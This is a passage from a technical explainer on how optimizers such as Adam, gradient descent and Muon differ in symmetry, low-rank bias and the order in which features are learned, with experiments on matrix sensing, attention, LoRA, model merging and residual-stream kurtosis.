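| 64 by 64 | 0.143 | 0.195 | 0.646 | 0.574 | 0.000 |
| 128 by 128 | 0.248 | 0.345 | 0.659 | 0.643 | 0.000 |
| 256 by 256 | 0.410 | 0.548 | 0.918 | 0.741 | 0.000 |

Gradient descent, scalar-Adam and Muon still had lower average errors than Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor at every size, but Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes. Singh kept Shampoo's damping, the constant it adds for stability, at 1 throughout, so tuning the damping might improve its results.

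Signum is a more serious exception, because it isn't equivariant and yet recovered the matrix almost perfectly. It needed a large learning rate that decayed slowly. On the 40 by 40 problem, stretching the decay from 20,000 to 40,000 and then 60,000 steps lowered its error from 0.445 to 0.054 and then to 0.000. At a third of that learning rate, the error stayed above 0.6. Singh checked whether the momentum had collapsed to a single singular direction, which would have explained the success, and found that it hadn't. Signum lost its near-perfect recovery when the hidden matrix was only approximately of rank 3.

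### Uneven step sizes and broken symmetry

Adam differs from gradient descent in several ways at once, so the table alone can't show why it recovers poorly. To isolate the cause, Singh built a family of optimizers called Adam-$p$, which changes only the divisor in Adam's update. Leaving out $\epsilon$, the divisor for weight $i$ is

$$\big(\sqrt{\hat v_i}\big)^{p}\; \bar s^{\,1-p}, \qquad \bar s = \sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(\hat v)}$$

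At $p = 1$ this is Adam, and at $p = 0$ it is scalar-Adam, because every weight has the same divisor. If two weights have second moments of 9 and 1, their divisors differ by a factor of 3 under Adam and 1.73 at $p = 0.5$, and are equal under scalar-Adam.

Across five settings running from Adam to scalar-Adam, the recovery error fell from 0.570 to 0.459, 0.348, 0.260 and 0.201, and the effective rank fell from 14.5 to 5.4. The size of the improvement depends on the learning rate. At a fixed rate of 0.001, the error fell from 0.576 to 0.201, but at 0.03 it fell only from 0.581 to 0.493, and at 0.1 it didn't fall at all. Scalar-Adam also needed about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the data.

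Lowering $p$ makes the step sizes more even and, at $p = 0$, restores the symmetry. Singh separated the two with an optimizer that has one divisor for each row of $U$ and $V$:

$$\Delta U_{i\cdot} = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m_{i\cdot}}{\sqrt{\tfrac1k \sum_j \hat v_{ij} + \epsilon}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of columns. The gauge rotation mixes entries within a row but preserves the row's length, so this rule is equivariant. Different rows still get different step sizes. The rule's recovery error was 0.461, only about 30% of the way from Adam's to scalar-Adam's, but its effective rank was about 60% of the way.

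Most of Adam's poor recovery therefore comes from uneven step sizes across rows, not from broken symmetry itself. Even the 30% may overstate the role of symmetry, because pooling along rows also evens out the steps within each row. The estimate is also rough, since the error varied by about 0.1 between the three seeds.

Rotating the starting weights gives more direct evidence. General rotations changed Adam's fitted matrix considerably in the comparison with signed permutations, but they did not systematically change the recovery error, which shifted by only $-0.008 \pm 0.017$ across twelve problems with four rotations each. This is because Singh drew the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, so a rotated start is as likely as the original one. For Adam, rotating the start has much the same effect as drawing another random seed, so one can predict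 that the solution will change but not whether it will get better or worse.

Symmetry also doesn't guarantee a good solution. Singh tried an equivariant rule that speeds up growth along weak directions by dividing each factor's gradient by a matrix computed from the other factor. Its error was 0.609, slightly worse than Adam's. To predict the solution, we therefore need to know the relative growth rates of strong and weak directions as well as the symmetry.

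### Sparse weights and low-rank matrices

Adam can also favor a simple solution if the simplicity lies along the coordinate axes. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) studies training after the network has fitted its data, when random errors in the labels keep the weights moving among solutions of nearly equal loss. Over a long time, SGD drifts towards solutions with a small sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, while Adam drifts towards solutions with a small sum of the square roots of those entries.

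The difference matters in a diagonal linear network, where each input has its own coefficient $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$. If the inputs have equal variance and only one of $u_i$ and $v_i$ is nonzero, the corresponding diagonal entry is proportional to $|w_i|$. SGD is then biased toward a small $\sum |w_i|$, and Adam toward a small $\sum \sqrt{|w_i|}$. For example, the coefficients $(4, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$ both have $\sum |w_i| = 4$, but $\sum \sqrt{|w_i|}$ is 2 for $(4, 0)$ and about 2.83 for $(2, 2)$, so Adam favors the sparse pair. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Adam recovered sparse coefficients from less data than SGD did.

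Adam did not outperform SGD on products of several matrices, where the simple solution has low rank. Low rank doesn't show up in individual coordinates. For example, a matrix filled with ones has rank 1 but no zeros, while the identity matrix is mostly zeros but has full rank.

### The four-twin test

In a real network nobody knows the correct answer, so recovery error is unavailable. Singh proposes a test that needs only copies of the network, which he calls twins. For attention, it works as follows:

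1. Copy the starting network and rotate each head's query and key matrices by the same random rotation. This is the gauge twin, and its outputs should match the original's up to rounding.
2. Make an exact copy, the identity twin. If it drifts away from the original during training, the code isn't deterministic.
3. Make a noise twin by adding random numbers of about $10^{-7}$ to the original weights. Its drift shows how much training amplifies tiny errors.
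4. Draw fresh random weights for a different-init twin, which shows how far apart two unrelated runs end up.
5. Train all of them with the same optimizer and learning rate on the same data in the same order, and record how far each twin's outputs are from the original's.

The optimizer breaks the symmetry if the gauge twin drifts further than the noise twin.

Singh first applied the test to a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer that learned addition modulo 47. The network had no biases, and every step used the full training set. The table gives the distance between outputs on held-out examples, relative to the size of the outputs.

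| Optimizer and twin | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 100 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, gauge | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Adam, noise | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| SGD, gauge | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Scalar-Adam, gauge | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
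| Muon, gauge | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.023 | 0.85 |
| Muon, noise | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.040 | 0.87 |

Under Adam, the gauge twin separates from the original at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than the noise twin does. By the end of training, the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ of the original and the gauge twin are 56% apart. The gauge rotation doesn't change this product, so the two copies have learned different attention patterns. Their accuracy on held-out examples differs by at most 0.23 percentage points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the split.

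Muon's rows show why the noise twin is necessary. Muon's gauge twin ends even further from the original than Adam's does, but its noise twin drifts just as far. The drift comes from rounding errors that grow during the run, probably in the calculation of msign, not from the symmetry. Adam trained the embedding and output head in the Muon run, but this doesn't affect the test because the gauge rotation acts only on axes inside each attention head.

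The first-step split also appeared in a six-layer model trained on text in small batches. Under Adam, the gauge twin was at least 39 times as far from the original model as a noise twin whose perturbation was a hundred times stronger than usual. The two models still reached nearly equal validation losses, 1.579 and 1.585.

The low-rank bias partly carries over to attention. A head's $W_Q^\top W_K$ starts with random weights of ordinary size, so Singh measured the effective rank of the change made by training. After 1,500 steps on modular addition, this effective rank was 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 17.1 for Adam. Adam had a higher training loss than the others, but when it was trained to the same loss, the effective rank was 17.3. The difference between optimizers is much smaller than in matrix sensing, where Adam's effective rank was about three times that of gradient descent.

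### LoRA adapters

LoRA makes the first-step split easy to calculate. $B$ usually starts at zero, so both copies begin with $BA = 0$ whatever the rotation. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the full weight matrix, the gradient with respect to $B$ is $GA^\top$, while the gradient with respect to $A$ is zero. After one step, the products are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient descent:} \quad & BA = -\eta\, G A^\top A \\
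\text{Adam:} \quad & BA = -\eta\, \mathrm{sign}(G A^\top)\, A
\end{aligned}
$$

Replacing $A$ with $Q^\top A$ leaves $A^\top A$ unchanged, so gradient descent makes the same change to the model, but Adam makes a different one. Suppose the inner dimension is 2 and a row of $GA^\top$ is $(3, 1)$. Adam then changes that row of the model's weights along the sum of the two rows of $A$. If the inner axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the change is instead along 1.41 times the first row of $A$ alone, by the same arithmetic as in the original signGD example.

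In Singh's experiments, the adapter products of gauge twins trained with Adam differed by 79% after one step, on both modular addition and text. SGD, scalar-Adam and Muon kept the products equal to within rounding error. By the end of fine-tuning with Adam, the products differed by 97% on modular addition and 28% on text. The held-out losses differed by only up to 0.046 and 0.0008 respectively, so adapters with quite different updates can perform almost equally well.

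AdamW still ignores changes in the order or sign of an attention head's coordinates when it trains adapters, as *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) confirms.

### Merging models that started as the same function

Merging two models means averaging their weights. For gauge twins, one first has to undo the rotation, because averaging a matrix with a rotated copy of itself partly cancels it. Singh used Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation of each head that brings one model's query and key matrices closest to the other's. Merging two SGD twins trained on text raised the loss by 0.68 without alignment and did not raise it with alignment.

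After alignment, merging Adam's gauge twins still raised the loss on text by 0.052, only 3% of the 1.72 increase from merging two models trained from unrelated random weights. On modular addition, the corresponding percentage was about 0.1%. Merging Adam's noise twins did not raise the loss, so sensitivity to tiny errors can't explain the 0.052 increase.

Even this increase in loss disappears when the models share enough early training. Singh trained one text model, copied it, rotated the copy and continued training both. With 25 or 50 shared steps, merging raised the loss about as much as before. With 100 shared steps the increase fell to about 0.003, and with 300 it was gone. For copies fine-tuned from GPT-2's public weights, merging after alignment changed the loss by less than 0.0001.

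Even after 300 shared steps, the copies learned different products $W_Q^\top W_K$, which ended up 28% apart, compared with 54% without any shared training. The average of two solutions can have a low loss even when the solutions differ. Adam's broken symmetry is thus unlikely to be a practical obstacle to merging models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, provided that the models' rotations match.

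LoRA adapters don't need to be aligned before merging if we average their products $BA$ instead of their factors, because the rotation doesn't change $BA$. Merging the text adapters that were 28% apart in this way raised the loss by less than 0.00001.

### Reconstructing hyperspectral images

Hyperspectral images record many wavelengths for each pixel, which gives a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per wavelength band. These matrices are only approximately low rank. Singh took 2,000 pixels from each of four scenes, hid most of the entries and trained a product of rank at most 48 to fill them in. He then compared the fitted matrices at the same training loss.

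The table shows how far each optimizer's matrix was from gradient descent's, at the sparser of two sampling densities and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The first column compares two gradient descent runs with different learning rates.

| Scene | Gradient descent again | Scalar-Adam | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 0.004% | 0.059% | 17.80% |
| Indian Pines | 0.017% | 0.045% | 17.48% |
| Pavia University | 0.009% | 0.004% | 6.85% |
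| Salinas | 0.023% | 0.044% | 12.79% |

Scalar-Adam kept approaching gradient descent's solution as the learning rate fell. Dividing the whole gradient by one number changes the speed along gradient descent's path but not the path itself. Singh proves this for continuous training and confirms it numerically for scalar-Adam. Adam's distance from gradient descent's solution stopped shrinking at a level hundreds to thousands of times higher than scalar-Adam's. Lowering the learning rate therefore doesn't make Adam reach gradient descent's solution, as long as $\epsilon$ remains negligible.

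Adam and gradient descent don't differ in a consistent direction. With learning rates chosen by training loss, gradient descent predicted the hidden entries of Indian Pines and Pavia University better. When each optimizer used the learning rate with the lowest held-out error, Adam's error was 11% lower on Salinas at the higher density. On Pavia University, gradient descent was 7.6% better at one density and Adam was 7.0% better at a sparser one. At the smallest learning rates, Adam's effective rank was higher than gradient descent's on three scenes but lower on Botswana.

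### Rescaling one matrix against the other

Gradient descent's solution doesn't depend on a gauge rotation, but it does depend on how scale is divided between the query and key matrices. Multiplying the query matrix by $c$ and dividing the key matrix by $c$ preserves every attention score, but Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that no standard optimizer, including gradient descent, keeps the original and rescaled models equivalent if they share a learning rate.

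If weights are rotated without changing their product, their gradients rotate in the same way. But if one weight is enlarged and the other shrunk to keep the product fixed, the enlarged weight's gradient gets smaller. Suppose a model's output is $ab$, the loss is half the squared output, and the learning rate is 0.1. In the first step from $(1, 1)$, both gradient descent and Adam move to $(0.9, 0.9)$, where the output is 0.81. From $(2, 0.5)$, which has the same initial output, gradient descent moves to $(1.95, 0.3)$ and an output of 0.585, while Adam moves to $(1.9, 0.4)$ and an output of 0.76. Adam is less sensitive to the rescaling in this example because it ignores the change in gradient size. To produce the same output from both starting points, it would have to take a larger step for the enlarged weight.

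The effect can be large in a language model. Kim trained a model with 123.8 million weights, rescaled its matrix pairs by factors that increased with depth, and resumed training with AdamW and empty running averages. The rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001, but after 5,000 more steps the rescaled model had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the original. Periodically rescaling each pair so that both matrices had the same overall size lowered the rescaled model's perplexity to 20.85.

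Such imbalances also arise without deliberate editing. In deep layers of the public 410-million-weight Pythia model, the query and key matrices differ in size by a factor of up to about 6. LoRA has the same problem. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) found that most common optimizers update an adapter differently when one factor is larger and the other correspondingly smaller. Two checkpoints that give identical outputs can therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning run, even with an optimizer unaffected by rotations.

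## Allowing for how fast weak directions grow

Gradient descent and Muon are both unaffected by rotations of a weight matrix's rows and columns, but they reached different solutions in the matrix sensing test. The recovery error was 0.131 for gradient descent and 0.000 for Muon. To predict such differences, we also need to know how far each optimizer moves the weights along each singular direction of the gradient.

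### The spectral schedule

Many equivariant rules keep the gradient's singular directions and change only the singular values. Without momentum, their updates have the form

$$\Delta W = -\sum_i h(\sigma_i)\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Singh calls the function $h$ the spectral schedule. Gradient descent has $h(\sigma) = \eta\sigma$, and Muon has $h(\sigma) = \eta$ for every nonzero $\sigma$. If the gradient has singular values 10 and 1, a gradient descent step moves the weights ten times as far along the first direction as along the second, while a Muon step moves them equally far along both.

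Shampoo's first step lies between the two. If its damping constant is $\delta$, then $h(\sigma) = \eta\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}$. This is nearly constant for singular values well above $\sqrt\delta$ and nearly proportional to $\sigma$ for those well below it.

Adam has no spectral schedule, because its treatment of a singular direction depends on the axes. Take signGD and a gradient with diagonal $(10, 1)$. In these axes, the step has diagonal $(1, 1)$, just like Muon's. If we turn both the row and the column axes by 45 degrees, the gradient and its signs become

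$$\begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 5.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Translated back, the step has diagonal $(2, 0)$. In one basis signGD moves the weak direction more, relative to that direction's size, than gradient descent does, while in the other it doesn't move the weak direction at all.

### Two directions over several steps

Suppose a weight matrix starts at zero and the loss is half the squared distance between the matrix and a target with diagonal $(10, 1)$. The table compares gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and Muon without momentum with a learning rate of 0.5.

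| Step | Gradient descent, strong | Gradient descent, weak | Muon, strong | Muon, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 0.41 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 0.65 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 0.88 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Muon finishes the weak direction first. Gradient descent keeps the ratio at 10 to 1, so both directions are always at the same fraction of their targets. The schedule alone therefore doesn't make gradient descent learn strong directions first.

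When the model is a product of two matrices, as in matrix sensing, gradient descent learns strong directions first because early growth is exponential and faster for them. Suppose two directions have target strengths 10 and 1, and both start at $10^{-6}$. Gradient descent brings the strong one to 90% of its target at time 0.92 and the weak one at time 8.0. Under Muon, both strengths grow like $t^2$ until they reach their targets, the weak one at time 1 and the strong one at time 3.16. If training stops at time 2, gradient descent has learned a product of nearly rank 1, while Muon's has singular values 4 and 1.

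*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) proves both growth laws for two-layer linear networks that start from very small, suitably aligned weights. It also shows that in a simplified form of attention, gradient descent learns one head at a time, while Muon learns all heads together.

Because Muon's step size is constant, it can overshoot and oscillate once a direction is nearly learned. In the table's example, a learning rate of 0.3 would make the weak direction bounce between 0.9 and 1.2. Dragutinović and colleagues saw such oscillations in simulations, and momentum didn't remove them. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) reports similar behavior in a two-layer network trained on MNIST. Muon lowered the loss fastest at first, but its loss kept oscillating after about 400 steps and Adam overtook Muon. Switching from Muon to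 Adam after 40 steps gave the highest final test accuracy.

### Weak and strong shortcuts

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether nonlinear networks learn features in the same order. They lit up one pixel in each MNIST image, at a position that depended on the label, so a network could use either the digit or the pixel. Then they trained a small convolutional network with SGD and with Muon. At test time they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit and checked whether the network chose the digit's label or the pixel's.

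The network trained with SGD relied on the digit for much longer. By the end of training, it followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Extending the run from 10 to 100 epochs didn't change which feature the SGD network followed more often. A linear classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned both features but relied on them to different degrees.

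Dragutinović and colleagues compared the best accuracy that each run reached on digits without an added pixel. SGD did better when the pixel added in training was dim, and Muon did better when it was bright. This fits the two-direction example. A dim pixel is a weak feature, which gradient descent learns late and Muon learns right away. A bright pixel is the stronger feature, so gradient descent learns it first. The pattern was similar when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel, and Adam could also do worse than SGD. However, picking the best point in a run requires test images without the pixel, which may not be available in practice.

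In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) colored MNIST digits so that 99% of the training images of each digit had the same color, which made color a strong shortcut. The strongest components of the image data corresponded to color, while the digit's shape appeared in weaker ones. Muon learned to classify digits that lacked their usual color much earlier than signum and a normalized form of gradient descent with momentum did.

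Gradient descent's preference for simple solutions therefore hurts when the shortcut is the stronger feature and can help when it is the weaker, so knowing that a dataset contains a shortcut isn't enough to choose an optimizer.

### Structure shared between tasks

Equal growth can also prevent a network from learning a shared solution to several tasks. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. Each kind of input encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, but the correct answer depended only on the number. Each kind of input had its own encoder and each kind of output had its own decoder, with one shared 64 by 64 matrix between them.

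Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the other 35. The network trained with spectral descent (Muon without momentum and with an exact singular value decomposition) fitted the training data perfectly but did not get the other 35 right. The shared matrix in the SGD network had a rank of about 4, the number of underlying values, while the one in the spectral descent network had a much higher effective rank.

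This is because a direction useful for many combinations receives gradient from all of them. Under gradient descent, these contributions add up, so a shared solution grows faster than separate solutions for each combination. Muon removes this advantage by giving the shared direction and the separate ones equal steps.

Dragutinović and colleagues found the same failure in a small attention-only transformer. They arranged the numbers 1 to 8 in a circle and trained the model to continue sequences that moved around the circle by a fixed skip of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The model trained with SGD handled the unseen skip −2 nearly as well as the trained skip 2, but the models trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did not.

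This is weak evidence about language models, because SGD's success depended on unusual settings. It disappeared with cross-entropy loss, layer normalization, feed-forward layers or a head dimension of 8 instead of 12. Ordinary language models use the first three. For Muon, neither weight decay nor gradually introducing the skips solved the problem.

### Corrupted inputs and transfer to new tasks

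In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger networks on ordinary data. They trained ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-S on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, and two sizes of GPT-2 on web text. To test the image models, they corrupted images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts, at five strengths each. For the text models, they inserted, dropped and swapped letters or replaced them with letters from neighboring keys.

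| Network and measure | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, perplexity | 39.7 | not tested | 37.9 |
| GPT-2, 354 million weights, perplexity | 33.6 | not tested | 31.9 |

Lower perplexity is better. Muon has the best average in every row, but on ResNet-18 its lead over SGD is small, and SGD is slightly better on blur (27.19% against 27.05%) and digital artifacts (37.75% against 37.56%). Ruan and colleagues gave all optimizers the same training budget instead of training the models to the same accuracy on clean data, so part of Muon's lead may come from a better-trained model rather than from features that are especially resistant to corruption.

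The transfer tests used frozen image networks, with a new linear classifier trained on satellite photos, flowers, food and cars. Muon had the highest average in all eight comparisons, beating the second-best optimizer by 0.13 to 1.68 percentage points. Several of these leads are smaller than the variation between seeds. After instruction fine-tuning with Adam, language models pretrained with Muon also reached lower perplexity than those pretrained with Adam.

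In ViT-S, activations were spread over more directions with Muon than with SGD or Adam. Their effective rank, calculated here from squared singular values and averaged over layers, was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. SGD's was higher than Adam's, although in matrix sensing it was lower. So a preference for low-rank weight products doesn't have to produce low-rank activations.

Ruan and colleagues explain Muon's advantage with a model in which every class has one feature shared with related classes and one of its own. For example, nine dog breeds share a "dog" feature, and each has its own breed feature. If both kinds of feature are equally strong, gradient descent at first separates dogs from other animals ten times as strongly as it separates the breeds from each other. SignGD in axes aligned with the features gives the same ratio, while Muon gives $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. They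 prove that, at the same training loss, Muon's more balanced separation gives a larger average margin and a higher effective rank than signGD's. Muon also gives higher values of both than gradient descent until the loss becomes extremely small.

The two papers don't conflict, because they tested different data. The "dog" feature and the shared solution in the network with seven kinds of input both grow quickly under gradient descent because many examples contribute to them. This helps when the network only needs to learn the shared part, but hurts when it also has to learn finer distinctions. Ignoring a misleading feature doesn't help a network handle random noise or typos, so the tests by Ruan and colleagues provide no evidence about shortcuts. Evaluating their image networks on a benchmark with misleading backgrounds, such as Waterbirds, could test both claims at once.

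Learning weak directions quickly could also hurt when training labels or answers are wrong. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that Muon memorized corrupted data more and earlier than AdamW and SGD did, but memorized clean data less.

### The crossover between Muon and gradient descent

Singh measured how the comparison changes when the target is no longer exactly low rank. The target combined a rank-3 matrix with a tail, a matrix that shares no row or column directions with the main part:

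$$X = \sqrt{1-\tau^2}\,X_3 + \tau E$$

The tail holds a fraction $\tau^2$ of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values). Muon recovered the target better than gradient descent when the tail was small, but gradient descent did better once $\tau$ exceeded about 0.2, or 4% of the energy. Over ten seeds, the 95% interval for this crossover was 0.15 to 0.25, or about 2% to 6% of the energy. Adam, which lacks gradient descent's low-rank bias, did worst at every tail size shown.

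A 4% tail can consist of very weak directions. In a 40 by 40 matrix with three equally strong main directions and the tail spread evenly over the other 37, each tail direction would be about one seventeenth as strong as a main one. The network's measurements don't determine all these directions, so an optimizer that learns them quickly may still learn them incorrectly.

Muon's success on exactly low-rank targets is harder to explain, since equal growth by itself doesn't favor low rank. It may be because Muon, like signGD in the model of Sabanayagam and Lucey, can fully remove a direction that the target lacks. Singh leaves open how to derive the rank of the solution from the schedule, so the 4% figure is a measurement from one kind of problem, not a general threshold for choosing between the optimizers.

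### Rare classes and rare facts

Rare examples contribute little to the average gradient, so what they teach often lies along weak directions. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues derive exactly how this affects learning in a linear model. In their example, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. By their formulas, when gradient descent has learned half of the most common class's component, it has learned 30% of the rarest class's. Spectral descent has learned 65% of the rarest class's component by the time it has learned half of the most common class's.

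Both methods end with the same weights in this model, so the advantage exists only if training stops early. In the paper's experiments on small images, where common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones, Muon also did better than signum and normalized gradient descent on the rare classes, especially early in training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, studied rare facts in language models. They describe a layer that stores facts as

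$$W = \sum_k e_{o_k} e_{s_k}^\top$$

Here $e_{s_k}$ represents a question, such as where a building is, and $e_{o_k}$ represents the answer. If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, each fact has its own singular direction. At the start of training, a fact that appears ten times as often as another has a gradient component about ten times as large. Gradient descent therefore takes a step about ten times as large for the more frequent fact, while Muon takes nearly equal steps for both.

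To test this, they trained a transformer with 160 million weights on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. With Muon, Adam or SGD, the transformer quickly learned the facts about people who appeared often. For people who appeared rarely, SGD did poorly, Adam did better and Muon did best.

Wang and colleagues also applied Muon to only some of the matrices in a model trained on web text. The validation loss was 3.924 with Adam everywhere and 3.565 with the full Muon setup, though the two setups also differed in the parts that Muon never trains. Using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave 3.586, about 94% of the improvement. Using it only for the query and key matrices gave 3.893, about 9% of the improvement. A prediction about rare facts should therefore start with the optimizer that trains the value, output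 and feed-forward matrices.

Adam's treatment of rare facts depends on the axes. Wang and colleagues prove that signGD can learn common and rare facts equally well when the vectors for different facts use separate coordinates. When the vectors share coordinates, signGD can learn some facts almost completely while others remain near zero probability, even after a single step. Gradient descent and Muon each give the same results in both cases, because neither depends on the axes. The proof assumes that the vectors are perpendicular, which seems reasonable because Wang and colleagues measured average angles close to 90 degrees for 3,000 facts in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model.

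*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) likewise found in simulations that plain signGD failed to learn rare facts, while Muon learned common and rare facts more evenly than gradient descent did.

### Asking both questions about a weight matrix

To predict which features a weight matrix will learn first, we can start by checking which rotations don't affect its optimizer. If rotations of rows and columns don't affect it and it has a spectral schedule, the native axes don't matter for that matrix. We can then decompose the gradient into singular directions, find which ones carry the feature of interest, and apply the schedule. Gradient descent will tend to learn a weak feature late, while Muon will learn it alongside the strong ones. With momentum, the relevant singular values are those of the averaged gradient.

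For Adam, one has to compute the step in the native axes first. The movement along the gradient's singular direction $i$ is then

$$-u_i^\top\, \Delta W\, v_i$$

Comparing this number with $\sigma_i$ shows how the optimizer treats weak directions at that moment. In the signGD example, the numbers are 1 and 1 in the original axes, and 2 and 0 in the turned ones. They can change during training as the gradient's directions turn relative to the axes. The calculation leaves out any movement that pairs one direction's $u_i$ with another's $v_j$, so it describes only part of Adam's step.

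A weak direction may also be noise from a small batch. Repeating the decomposition on a second batch helps to check whether it is. If the same direction appears again, Muon is likely to learn it early. If it doesn't, Muon still takes full-sized steps along whatever noise remains in its momentum, and someone predicting from a single batch would mistake those steps for learning.

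## Predicting whether features line up with individual coordinates

The singular directions of a gradient help predict how fast a network learns a feature, but not where the feature ends up in the activations. A single coordinate of the residual stream may track it, or every coordinate may carry a small part of it. Inspecting coordinates one at a time works only in the first case, so it matters whether the native basis is privileged, meaning that its individual axes differ statistically from random directions in the same space.

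### Two sources of a privileged basis

Some operations in the network, such as the nonlinear function in the feed-forward (MLP) layers, treat each coordinate separately. This function makes the neurons' axes special under any optimizer. For example, ReLU turns $(3, -1)$ into $(3, 0)$. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same vector is $(1.41, -2.83)$, which ReLU turns into $(1.41, 0)$, or $(1, 1)$ in the original axes.

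The optimizer is the other possible source of this alignment. To study its effect alone, researchers need a part of the network with few entrywise operations. The residual stream comes close, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices.

The main exception is normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own trained scale. RMSNorm skips the subtraction but usually keeps the separate scales. If RMSNorm has one scale for all coordinates, it commutes with every rotation, so any privileged basis in the stream must come from training or rounding errors.

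### Kurtosis

If a feature points in a random direction, each of the stream's $d$ coordinates receives about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length. With 1,280 coordinates that is 2.8%, so no coordinate should stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed to check this with the kurtosis of a token's activations $x_1, \dots, x_d$:

$$\kappa = \frac{\tfrac1d\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^4}{\Big(\tfrac1d\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2\Big)^2}$$

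Here $\mu$ is the average activation. Doubling all activations leaves $\kappa$ unchanged. The fourth power gives the largest coordinates most of the influence.

One can draw a random direction by taking $d$ independent samples from a Gaussian distribution and rescaling the list to length 1. Its coordinates therefore look like Gaussian samples, which have a kurtosis of 3. (For a finite list the average is $3(d-1)/(d+1)$, or 2.995 with 1,280 coordinates.) A sum of features along random directions is again Gaussian, so the activations as a whole should also have a kurtosis of about 3.

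In a vector of 1,000 Gaussian coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, setting one coordinate to 6 raises the kurtosis to about 4, and setting it to 20 raises it to about 83. The maximum for $d$ coordinates is roughly $d$, reached when all but one are zero.

Some papers report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so a random direction scores 0 instead of 3. The difference matters when kurtosis is near 3 but is negligible when it is 1,800.

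A high kurtosis shows that the basis is privileged, but a value of 3 doesn't show that it isn't. Features along the coordinate axes also give 3 if their strengths follow a Gaussian distribution. Kurtosis can also miss a weak alignment that involves many ordinary coordinates, because it depends heavily on the few largest coordinates.

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Tim Dettmers found that certain residual stream coordinates in large transformers reach up to 20 times the size of any other. To find out why such large values lie along single coordinates, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 200 million weights and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. They counted any activation larger than 6 as an outlier. In a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with at least one outlier. Kurtosis was far above 3 along the original coordinates and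 almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

They first replaced LayerNorm with a single-scale RMSNorm. The model trained just as well, and its activations had, if anything, slightly heavier tails, so LayerNorm was not necessary for the outliers to appear.

Elhage and colleagues also found evidence against rounding error as the reason features line up with coordinates. Adding a small number to a much larger one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping features of different sizes in different coordinates. But when they rotated all the matrices of the trained model, its test loss of about 3.02 changed by much less than it does between random seeds.

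They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, while the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both matched the ordinary model's loss to within noise, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. In the axes the layers compute in, the heavy tails remained with the shared rotation, but only small tails remained with independent rotations.

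The shared-rotation result is weaker evidence than it seems. In exact arithmetic, that model is the ordinary one with its stream written in other coordinates, so Adam has to train it in the same way. The result is therefore evidence only against rounding in the stream as an explanation. Independent rotations change more, because Adam's update axes no longer match from one layer to the next. That model has almost no outliers, which suggests that large outliers need many layers to push along the same axes. Its loss is also normal, so the network doesn't need large outliers, even though rotating weights across a whole transformer slows Adam down.

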